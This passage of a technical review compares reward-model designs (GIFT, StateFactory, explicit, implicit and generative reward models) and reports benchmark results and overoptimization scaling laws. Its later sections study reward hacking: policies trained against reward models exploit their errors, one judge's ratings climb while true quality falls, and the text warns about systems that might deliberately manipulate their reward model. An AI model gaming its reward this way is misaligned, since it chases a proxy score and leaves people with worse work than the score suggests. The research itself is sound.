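In GIFT, a person demonstrates a task without having to state the goal. GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with ordinary movements and writes down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies." When new objects appear, GPT-4o uses this description to match each one to an object from training or label it irrelevant. For example, it might match modeling clay to the paintbrush, and the robot would then score the clay with the weights it learned for the paintbrush. The learned reward, a weighted sum of features, doesn't change.

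The researchers tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with a simulated robot arm and more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often each method correctly identified which of two movements the person would prefer. GIFT did 7% better than the next best method on the two simpler tasks and 20% better on the two harder ones. Methods based on appearance or on the similarity of object names made mistakes such as treating a broomstick or a toothbrush as a paintbrush.

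The most informative comparison used GPT-4o to match the objects without giving it an intent. This version did worse than GIFT on all four tasks and often classified relevant objects as irrelevant. Both versions had the same prior knowledge, so that knowledge alone doesn't explain GIFT's advantage. However, GIFT's intent sentence also carried information from the demonstrations, which the other version never received, and GIFT made additional calls to the model. The experiment shows that information about intent helps, but not that it has to be written as a sentence. Giving GPT-4o the demonstrations directly, without asking it to write down an intent, would test whether the sentence is needed.

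GPT-4o's prior knowledge was still essential, because nothing in the demonstrations shows that clay is an art supply. GIFT also can't correct the reward it extends. If the cleaning robot's weight on vases is zero, matching a lamp to a vase gives the lamp a weight of zero too. The researchers prove that, under a smoothness assumption, matching a new object to a very similar one gives it nearly the same score that the learned reward would have given it directly, but that score may be wrong.

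In tests with a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favored packing the clay and storing an iPhone among valuables. As in the simulations, the language model received written descriptions of the objects, so these tests don't show whether it could work from a camera image. The method also has no way to abstain when the person's intent is unclear.

### Dividing a scene into objects and attributes

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the format alone. Its system, StateFactory, uses a language model to turn a text description of a scene into a list of objects and their attributes. It describes the goal the same way and scores how closely the two descriptions match.

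Suppose the goal is a hot mug in a cabinet, and the scene contains a hot mug on a table. The system finds the object most like the goal's mug. If the temperatures match completely and the locations not at all, the average attribute score is 0.5. Multiplying by 1 for the correct object gives a reward of 0.5. In practice, a small embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers, measures each similarity, so partial matches also count.

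The researchers compared predicted and true rewards on 2,454 action sequences from five text environments, including household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. In the expert sequences, the true reward rose in equal steps from start to goal. The results below are EPIC distances, so lower is better.

StateFactory's average distance was 0.297, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.82. That distance was 8% lower than the 0.322 of a language model that read the sequence and gave a score directly, and 60% lower than the 0.738 of VLWM-critic, a reward model trained on other data. The comparison with VLWM-critic means little, because its distance is slightly worse than that of an unrelated reward. A rule that raised the reward at every step, without reading anything, had a distance of 0.540.

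The researchers also trained conventional reward models on individual environments. These models did well in the environment they were trained on, but their error rose by an average of 138% in the others. A model trained on all five environments had a distance of 0.282, slightly better than StateFactory's, so broad training data could make up for the lack of explicit structure.

Further tests varied the format and the language model separately:

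| What changed | Version | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Format, with gpt-oss-20b | Raw observations | 0.57 |
| | Relevant facts as separate sentences | 0.43 |
| | Sentences grouped by object | 0.35 |
| | Objects with separate attributes | 0.30 |
| Language model, with objects and attributes | gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 0.30 |
| | gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.36 |
| | Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 0.41 |
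| | Qwen3-30B, standard version | 0.55 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 0.58 |

The improvement from 0.57 to 0.43 came from letting the language model remove irrelevant details, so it partly reflects the model's knowledge. The improvement from 0.43 to 0.30 is good evidence that the format helps, because the same model processed the same scenes and only the layout of its output changed. Listing attributes separately helps because facts about the mug's color don't obscure a change in its location.

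Changing the language model had an even larger effect and could nearly double the distance. With weaker models, the structured format lost its advantage. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b had a distance of 0.36 with StateFactory and 0.324 when it scored sequences directly. Qwen3-14B had a distance of 0.58 with StateFactory and at most 0.424 with direct scoring. The structure appears to help only when the model can fill it in accurately. Even with the best model, direct scoring was more accurate in two of the five environments, a block-stacking task and a text adventure.

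StateFactory's rewards also helped an agent choose its actions. The agent's success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks, from 23% to 35% on science tasks and from 85% to 93% on stacking blocks. The baseline agent had no separate reward signal, so these gains don't show how much the format contributed.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

GIFT and StateFactory both depend on judging which things are alike. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested how much those judgments matter when the learner and the ratings stay the same.

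The researchers collected human ratings of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other qualities, including honesty and fairness. Other people rated how similar the actions were, and the researchers also obtained similarity scores from about 20 language and embedding models. Each set of similarity scores formed a table that determined how much a rating of one action affected the learner's estimates for the others. In a neural network, the inner product of gradients has the same role.

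As a simplified example, suppose the learner estimates a rating of 50 for any unknown action and then learns that stealing a quarter has a rating of 10. If the similarity between stealing and not paying the driver is 0.8, the estimate for not paying falls by 0.8 × 40, to 18. If the similarity is 0.1, the estimate falls only to 46, and the learner may try the action.

The learner practiced on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, choosing from ten at a time and receiving the human rating of its choice. The researchers then stopped the learning and let it choose among the other 25. The more a model's similarity scores resembled people's, the better the learner did on the unseen actions. For morality, the rank correlation between this resemblance and average reward was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between practiced and unseen actions, which the learner uses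 to apply the ratings to new cases.

The results for safety during practice were mixed. A learner with more human-like similarities earned more reward but took slightly more actions rated below 50 for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that these extra actions were rated just below 50, and that severely bad actions became much rarer. Human-like similarities did not significantly help with difficulty ratings for unseen actions, perhaps because the difficulty of an action varies from person to person.

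Models with human-like similarities could differ from the others in other ways too, so the researchers changed the similarities directly. They gradually shifted each model's similarity scores toward the human ones, and performance improved on every measure. When they replaced the human similarities with ones based on the length of each description, the learner's average morality score on unseen actions fell from 71 to 52, and bad choices rose from about 18 to 438 out of 1,000.

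Every version of the learner stored values in the same numerical format, learned from ratings of the same actions, and read no text. Their results differed because of prior knowledge about which actions are alike, whether a language model or people supplied it. When Wynn and colleagues let nine language models choose actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. Those models had already learned much about human morality, so the task was too easy to show whether expressing values in words gave them any further advantage.

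## Reward models for language models compared on fixed test sets

For language models, researchers have no true reward to check a reward model against, so they measure its accuracy on pairs of responses that a person or a trusted judge has already ranked. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. These tests allow close comparisons between formats because two reward models can be built from the same language model, trained on the same pairs and tested on the same questions.

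### Three ways to get a reward from a language model

A language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h(x, y). Normally it uses this list to compute the probability of each possible next token. An explicit reward model uses it to compute one weighted sum:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where u is a list of weights that training fits together with the rest of the network.

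An implicit reward model has no added layer. It compares the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π(y|x), with the probability π₀(y|x) that the same model gave before training:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where β is a fixed scale. If training doubles a response's probability, the reward is β ln 2, whether the original probability was one in ten or one in a trillion. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots on preference pairs, fits exactly this reward, so every chatbot trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model.

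A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. In the simplest version, the developer adds a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of one token as the reward:

r(x, y) = π(Yes | x, y, question)

Other versions show the model two responses and ask which is better. The model may answer at once or write out its reasoning first.

### How one correction spreads in each type

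Earlier studies had found that implicit models rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit ones. To find out why, Razin and colleagues calculated how training on one pair changes the score of some other response, using the inner product of gradients that governs such effects in general. They simplified the problem by freezing the hidden representations, so that only the last layer learns. For an explicit model, training on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the score of a response y′ to a prompt x′ by

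Δr(x′, y′) ≈ η · g · [h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻))]

Here η is the step size and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The score of y′ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The wording of y′ affects this change only through its representation. Pretraining tends to give similar representations to responses with similar meanings, so a correction to "yes" should carry over to "sure."

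The formula for an implicit model pairs every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. It multiplies each pair's inner product by a coefficient

ρ = same − p − q + m

where "same" is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The number p is the probability the model gives to the new token in the training token's place, q is the reverse, and m measures how much the model's predictions in the two places overlap. When two different tokens would each fit well in the other's place, p and q are large and ρ can be negative. Rewarding a word can then lower the reward of its synonym.

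For example, suppose a model choosing a one-word answer gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1. A training step that favors "yes" over "no" raises the raw score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. Because the probabilities must add to 1, the logarithm of the probability rises by about 0.08 for "yes" and falls by about 0.12 for "no" and about 0.02 each for "sure" and "nope." The implicit reward of "sure" therefore falls and is no higher than that of "nope," even though "sure" means the same as "yes."

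Razin and colleagues proved a version of this for tokens that never appear in the training responses. The proof assumes frozen representations, one-token responses and training data that both types of model can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, no matter how long training lasts or how informative the representations are. This is because the model keeps a separate list of weights for each token, and training never changes the lists for unseen tokens.

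The explicit model has no such limit. With enough training, it correctly ranks every pair that the max-margin rule ranks correctly. This rule uses the smallest weights that score each chosen response at least 1 higher than its rejected partner. The guarantee depends on the representations, because the rule will misrank unseen responses if pretraining has put "sure" closer to "no" than to "yes."

### A test with paraphrases

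Real responses have many tokens and real training changes the whole network, so the researchers tested the prediction without these simplifications. They took 80 prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes," and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no." They trained explicit and implicit reward models on four small language models to prefer agreement.

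Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. When the responses were reworded, with phrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope," the explicit models remained 100% accurate, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. A generative version that answered Yes or No without reasoning also scored 100%.

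The implicit models' accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so they almost always preferred disagreement. The theorem predicts 50% for single tokens, but in longer responses the negative coefficients can shift a paraphrase's reward in the wrong direction. The 2% figure exaggerates the general problem because the test had only two new ways of agreeing and two of disagreeing, so a consistent mistake about a few phrases was enough to produce it.

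### Six models under two kinds of shift

The main experiment used more varied material and six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one group of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat, and another on 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. Every reward model ranked more than 99% of its training pairs correctly. The table gives average accuracy on familiar material, under token-level shift (such as paraphrases) and under domain shift (such as code).

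| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit | Generative, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
| | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

Explicit models did better than implicit ones under both token-level shifts. On the paraphrased chat responses, the explicit model scored higher in all 18 comparisons (six language models with three random seeds each), but its accuracy was still more than six points lower than on the original wording.

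Under domain shift, the chat-trained implicit models scored almost ten points higher than the explicit ones. Most of that lead came from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, where the implicit models scored 73.7% to the explicit models' 51.3%. The implicit models also led on code, by 83.0% to 75.4%, but the two types tied at about 59% on RewardMATH. Among the models trained on mathematics, the implicit ones did better on code, and both types scored at or below chance on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining the implicit models' advantage to future work.

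When the training data changed from chat to other mathematics, explicit models rose from 51.3% to 98.8% on the RewardBench mathematics problems, while implicit models fell from 73.7% to 51.5% despite the more relevant data. This fits the idea that implicit models learn cues tied to particular tokens, because the wording of one set of solutions may be a poor guide to the next. It also means that neither type is generally better outside the training distribution. A developer has good reason to choose an explicit model if they expect familiar questions in new wording, but not if they expect new kinds of task.

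Two other differences between the types could have produced these results. An implicit model uses the representations of every token in the response, while an explicit model uses only the last token's. An implicit reward also subtracts the starting model's log-probability. The researchers therefore built an explicit model that averages over all the tokens and an implicit model without the subtraction. In tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each variant behaved much like the standard version of its type.

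### Does an implicit model have to learn to produce the answer?

A rival explanation for the implicit models' weakness is that they might have to learn to find correct answers as well as check them, because training an implicit model to score correct answers highly also makes it more likely to write them. An explicit model only has to learn to check answers, which on some tasks is easier than finding them.

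A model can rank solutions correctly by implicit reward and still rarely produce a correct one, because the implicit reward depends on how much training changed a solution's probability, not on how probable the solution is. Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in a trillion attempts, and training doubles the probability of every correct solution relative to the wrong ones. Each correct solution then scores β ln 2 more than each wrong one, so the model ranks every pair correctly, but it still solves the problem only about twice in a trillion attempts.

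Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. The researchers trained reward models built on Pythia-1B, a small language model, with 1,000 networks of ten points each. On 200 new networks, the implicit models correctly ranked 99.3% of the pairs and the explicit models 98.0%. The implicit models did not produce a single correct route when asked to write one, even for the networks they had trained on.

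The need to generate answers therefore can't be the general reason implicit models rank badly. It may still matter when developers use the trained model as a chatbot, which has to write good answers as well as recognize them.

### Scores compared with verdicts in words

In an early comparison, *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) trained explicit and generative reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. It tested them on unseen UltraFeedback pairs and on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

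| Reward model | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 73–74% | Below 78.9% |
| Generative, verdict only | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| Generative, with reasoning, best training method | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| Untrained judge, verdict only | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Untrained judge, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75–78% |

On familiar data, the trained models were nearly equal. On RewardBench, both trained generative models in the table beat the explicit one. The model that wrote out its reasoning did about as well as the verdict-only model on both chat categories and on reasoning problems. It was clearly better on safety, scoring 91.0% compared with 81.8% for the best model without written reasoning.

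The differences were larger when Mahan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a narrower training set, UltraInteract, which contains multi-step solutions in mathematics, code and logic. On familiar data, the models without written reasoning scored about 94%, and the best reasoning model scored 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning problems, the explicit model did worse than guessing and the verdict-only generative model scored 70.8%. Both did worse than a judge that wrote out its reasoning but had no preference training, which scored 76.6%. The best reasoning model scored 87.2%. In the other RewardBench categories, the untrained judge scored highest at 78.0%, followed by the trained reasoning model at 75.0%.

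### Is it the reasoning or the training?

Several of Mahan and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning but learned to do so in different ways. One learned by imitating its own explanations that had led to correct verdicts. It scored 67.4% on familiar data, no better than before training. The best model also learned from explanations that had led to wrong verdicts, using DPO to make the good explanations more likely than the bad ones. It scored 73.9%, and the difference in accuracy between these two models is due entirely to the training method.

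A third model learned from explanations whose writer had already seen the correct verdict. It matched the best model on familiar data but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. The paper suggests that these explanations were unlike anything the model would have written itself, so it could reproduce them only on familiar material. With the same format and starting model, but with other language models writing the first round of explanations, RewardBench accuracy ranged from 63.4% to 78.3%, depending on the writer and the number of training rounds.

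One example shows what successful training changed. A user asks for two ocean animal species, and one response names two while the other names three. The untrained judge writes at length about detail and helpfulness and chooses the longer list. The trained judge also describes the shorter answer as lacking detail, but chooses it because the user asked for two.

Part of the result also comes from extra computation, because the reasoning models generated 32 separate judgments of each pair and took a majority vote. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench after chat training. If that gain applies to the best model, a single judgment would have scored about 78.1%, slightly less than the verdict-only model's 78.9%. After training on UltraInteract, voting added 4.9 points, much less than the 16-point gap on reasoning problems. Written reasoning therefore seems to help with unfamiliar reasoning problems,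 but its overall advantage after chat training may come from repeated sampling.

A critique's value also depends on the ability of the model that writes it. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same labeled preference data. An ordinary explicit model scored 73.8% on RewardBench. Accuracy rose to 82.2% when GPT-4o, a much stronger model, added a written critique to each response, but fell to 68.7% when the small model learned to write its own critiques. All three versions ended in a numerical score, so the output format doesn't explain these differences. On another test set, RM-Bench, GPT-4o's critiques brought no gain, and the ordinary model and the one with those critiques both scored about 62% to 63%.

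A correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares two generative models from the same training pipeline. The first was rewarded only for correct verdicts, while the second's reward also depended on whether its reasons matched those people give. The first model did not learn a reliable notion of whether code is correct. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss this fault.

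### Is there an advantage without written reasoning?

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit models with generative models that did not reason before answering. Both kinds again started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on the same 400,000 preference pairs. The generative model read both responses and answered with a single letter, A or B.

| Test | Explicit | Generative |
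|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| RewardBench: chat | 80.7% | 88.6% |
| RewardBench: difficult chat | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| RewardBench: safety | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| RewardBench: average | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | 76.0% | 80.3% |

The explicit model was better on familiar data, and the generative model was better on every unfamiliar set. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the explicit version averaged 72.8% on RewardBench and the generative version averaged 78.8%. *RRC* (2026) reports a similar comparison, also using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a shared preference dataset. Generative models were significantly better at ranking responses, but the advantage nearly disappeared when their judgments were used as the reward for training a policy.

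These results seem to conflict with those of Razin and colleagues, whose generative models behaved much like explicit ones. After chat training, the two types were within a point of each other under both token-level and domain shift. But the experiments differed in several ways. Razin and colleagues' generative models judged one response at a time and learned from at most 2,000 pairs, while those of Wang and colleagues compared two responses and learned from 200 times as many pairs. Seeing both responses could help a model detect that only one follows an instruction. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Mahan and colleagues also trained PairRM, which reads both responses and outputs a score, and it did worse on RewardBench than their verdict-only generative model.

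Wang and colleagues blame overfitting. In their view, an explicit model can fit the training pairs too easily, while a generative model has to process a long prompt with two responses and therefore learns patterns that are less superficial. In a further test, which partly supports this explanation, they also trained the explicit model to keep predicting the text of good responses, which should make it harder for the model to discard what it learned in pretraining. The 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench average rose from 74.1% to 77.4%, which closed more than half of the gap to the generative model. The smaller model's average fell from 72.8% to 71.2%, so whether the added training helps depends on the starting model.

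GRAM is a generative model with two additions to its training. It is first trained to write pairs of responses to the same prompt, and its preference training then discourages complete certainty in either answer. Together, these additions raised the RewardBench average from 80.0% to 85.1% without changing the format, a gain almost as large as the difference between the explicit and generative baselines.

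The preference data can matter as much as the training procedure. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the data. The researchers fitted an explicit reward layer to the frozen representations of a Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets in turn, and tested every version on the same chat pairs. Two of the datasets produced fairly large score differences between chosen and rejected responses but contained few comparisons relevant to the test. The models trained on them did worse than one trained on a dataset with better coverage. To do well, a model needed training pairs with both good coverage and clear score differences.

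### What fixed test sets miss

Public benchmarks usually compare finished reward models that differ in training data and starting model. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that most of the best models on long responses are explicit, but on mathematical reasoning generative models exceed 90% while most explicit ones reach only about 70%. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests varied preferences, includes three models built on Llama: an implicit one that scored 55.4% and two explicit ones that scored 64.7% and 68.0%. These results fit the matched experiments, but they could also reflect differences in training data.

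A fixed set has the further problem that developers can tune their models to it, deliberately or not. It may also contain few of the cases on which good models differ. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, addressed this by searching for disagreements. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and, for every two reward models A and B, looked for the prompts and responses with the largest value of

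D = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|

For example, if A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.7, the score differences are 0.7 and −0.4, and the value is |0.7 − (−0.4)| = 1.1. The researchers compared ten reward models on responses to 1,000 rewritten prompts and kept the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 pairs of models. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference evaluator to determine which response was better in each of the 450 cases.

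The resulting order differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark. The top-ranked model, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, agreed with the reference evaluator in 91.6% of its cases. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it ranked far higher on RewardBench 2. The order was stable when the process was repeated with different prompts and responses, whereas choosing the test cases at random gave much less consistent rankings.

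The ten agreement rates measure how often each model matches the evaluator in its sharpest disagreements with these particular rivals. When two models disagree about which response is better, only one can match the evaluator, and the rates average almost exactly 50%. The 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that this model ranks ordinary pairs worse than chance. Replacing the rivals would change the test cases and perhaps the order of the models.

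The choice of test can reverse the order of two models. An older Skywork model won 44.1% of its disputes, while its successor, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won 24.9%. On *RMGAP*, the newer model scored higher, 68.0% to 64.7%. Both results can be right because the first test looks for extreme disagreements and *RMGAP* covers a planned range of preferences.

The results also depend on the reference evaluator's preferences. The evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 cases. Still, in one of the failures that Luo and colleagues describe, two responses to a question about what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff both explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth. A Skywork model preferred the shorter response and the evaluator preferred the longer one. Luo and colleagues count this as a bias toward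 brevity, but someone who wanted a quick answer might agree with the Skywork model.

All ten models in the study give numerical scores, so the new ranking can't show whether generative models would win more disputes. But even models with the same kind of output can differ widely. The 27-billion-parameter winner and the older 8-billion-parameter model both came from the Skywork project, yet their agreement rates were 47 points apart.

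Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. In Razin and colleagues' chat experiment, explicit models separated familiar responses by an average of 1.01 standard deviations and implicit models by 0.81, and wider separation can make a reward easier for a policy to learn from. Fixed tests and searches for disagreement both use responses from models that were not trained to score well on the reward model under test. The ranking of reward models can reverse once a policy is trained to do so.

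## Reward models compared while a policy is trained against them

A fixed test measures how often a reward model is wrong. When a policy trains against the model, it also matters which responses the model gets wrong, because training makes high-scoring responses more common even when those scores are wrong.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives the highest possible score to one worthless response in a thousand. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the model ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly on a fixed test. But if a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the result is worthless 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it is worthless 63% of the time.

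Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so it only finds errors among responses that the policy already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the weights and then samples from the new policy, so it can reach responses that the original policy would almost never produce.

### Rising scores and falling quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the policy gets worse. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference evaluator. They trained smaller explicit reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels, then optimized policies against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the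 reference score rose and then fell.

They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's responses. For best-of-n sampling this equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the reference score followed these formulas:

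R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, the slope α − 2βd is zero at the peak, so d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gain is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The divergence there is d² = 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt to reach. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested it up to n = 60,000.

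Ordinary random noise in the scores would not produce the fall. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. A response that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. High scores overestimate quality, but a higher score still indicates higher expected quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to errors outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies trained against them lost quality more slowly. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that the formulas may fail for systems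 that can.

The amount of preference data also limits how much a policy can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks reward hacking. Data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M only from 2.5 to 3.6. In their experiments with explicit reward models, the peak reference score followed this pattern closely, although ln M without the square root fitted some of the results about as well.

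Quality also peaks and then declines when the reward model is implicit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also described how quality changed with divergence in these methods. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

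### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of generative reward model on creative writing. Both read two stories and answer A or B, but one writes out its reasoning first. Both started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The reference evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. The researchers trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as better, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on its choices for other pairs. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size.

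Next, the researchers trained policies with online DPO. The policy writes two new stories for each prompt, the judge chooses one, and training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. Because this changes the policy, the distribution of stories the judge compares shifts throughout training.

The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of training to track quality, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The table gives the answer-only judge's advantage, measured as the difference between the two policies' highest ratings.

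| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only advantage (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval lies entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons. Each setting had one training run per judge, so the table can't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

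A reasoning judge can fail by giving the policy it is training higher ratings while the reference evaluator rates that policy lower. This happened in one run where the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters. In a separate set of ratings, the policy reached 803 Elo at step 320 but fell to 501 by step 460, which means the reference evaluator would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. The final figure of 501 somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the rating was 577 ten steps earlier.

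Accuracy on fixed data poorly predicted how good a policy a reward model would train, even when the format stayed the same. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

This can happen because mistakes differ in their effect on training. Suppose one judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, with no pattern, and another is wrong on only 17%, but always because it favors stories that open with a storm. Over many updates, the first judge's mistakes partly cancel out, while the second's all push the policy toward storms. As more stories open that way, the second judge's mistakes become more common. Raychev and colleagues offer a similar argument in terms of gradients but did not measure whether it explains their results.

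#### How much of the result comes from the format

The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of written reasoning from the effect of the objective. The answer-only judges learned to imitate correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The reward didn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a judge could have learned arguments that worked for Reddit stories but not for the stories the policy wrote later.

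The reference evaluator may also have favored the answer-only judges. It was an answer-only model from the same family as all the judges, and could share preferences with the answer-only ones that the reasoning ones lack. To check, the researchers used a larger Qwen3 model, also without reasoning, to compare the best policies from two settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show whether the reference evaluator was biased.

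The answer-only policy won far less often with the second judge than its ratings predict. With 4-billion-parameter judges, its 135-point advantage implies that it should win about 68% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40, or 42.5%. With 14-billion-parameter judges, it should have won about 82%, but it won 25 of 40, or 62.5%. The second judge used different instructions and saw few stories, but the shortfall in both settings suggests that some of the original advantage may be specific to the reference evaluator.

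High ratings didn't guarantee varied writing either. When both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line.

Across the eight settings, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of roughly 110 to 145 Elo in peak rating, about the same as the average difference of 126 between the two types of judge. Increasing the judge's size helped even when it was already larger than the policy. These findings are a good reason to test judges during training, but they come from one model family and one kind of writing, so they are only weak evidence for avoiding written reasoning.

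### Good rankings, weak scores

How a developer turns a verdict into a reward also affects the outcome. *RRC* found that generative models lost most of their ranking advantage when they supplied the reward for training, and it also tested a remedy. The researchers trained explicit and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs, although the generative models also learned from explanations people had written for their choices.

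The usual method has the generative model compare each new response with a reference response and uses the probability of its verdict as the reward. After the model writes out its reasoning, this probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so a response that is slightly better than the reference gets nearly the same reward as one that is far better.

For example, suppose a policy writes four responses, and a judge finds that the first three beat the reference. Their rewards might be 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, which discourages the fourth response but doesn't distinguish among the first three. If the judge instead compares the four with one another and the reward is the number of wins, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

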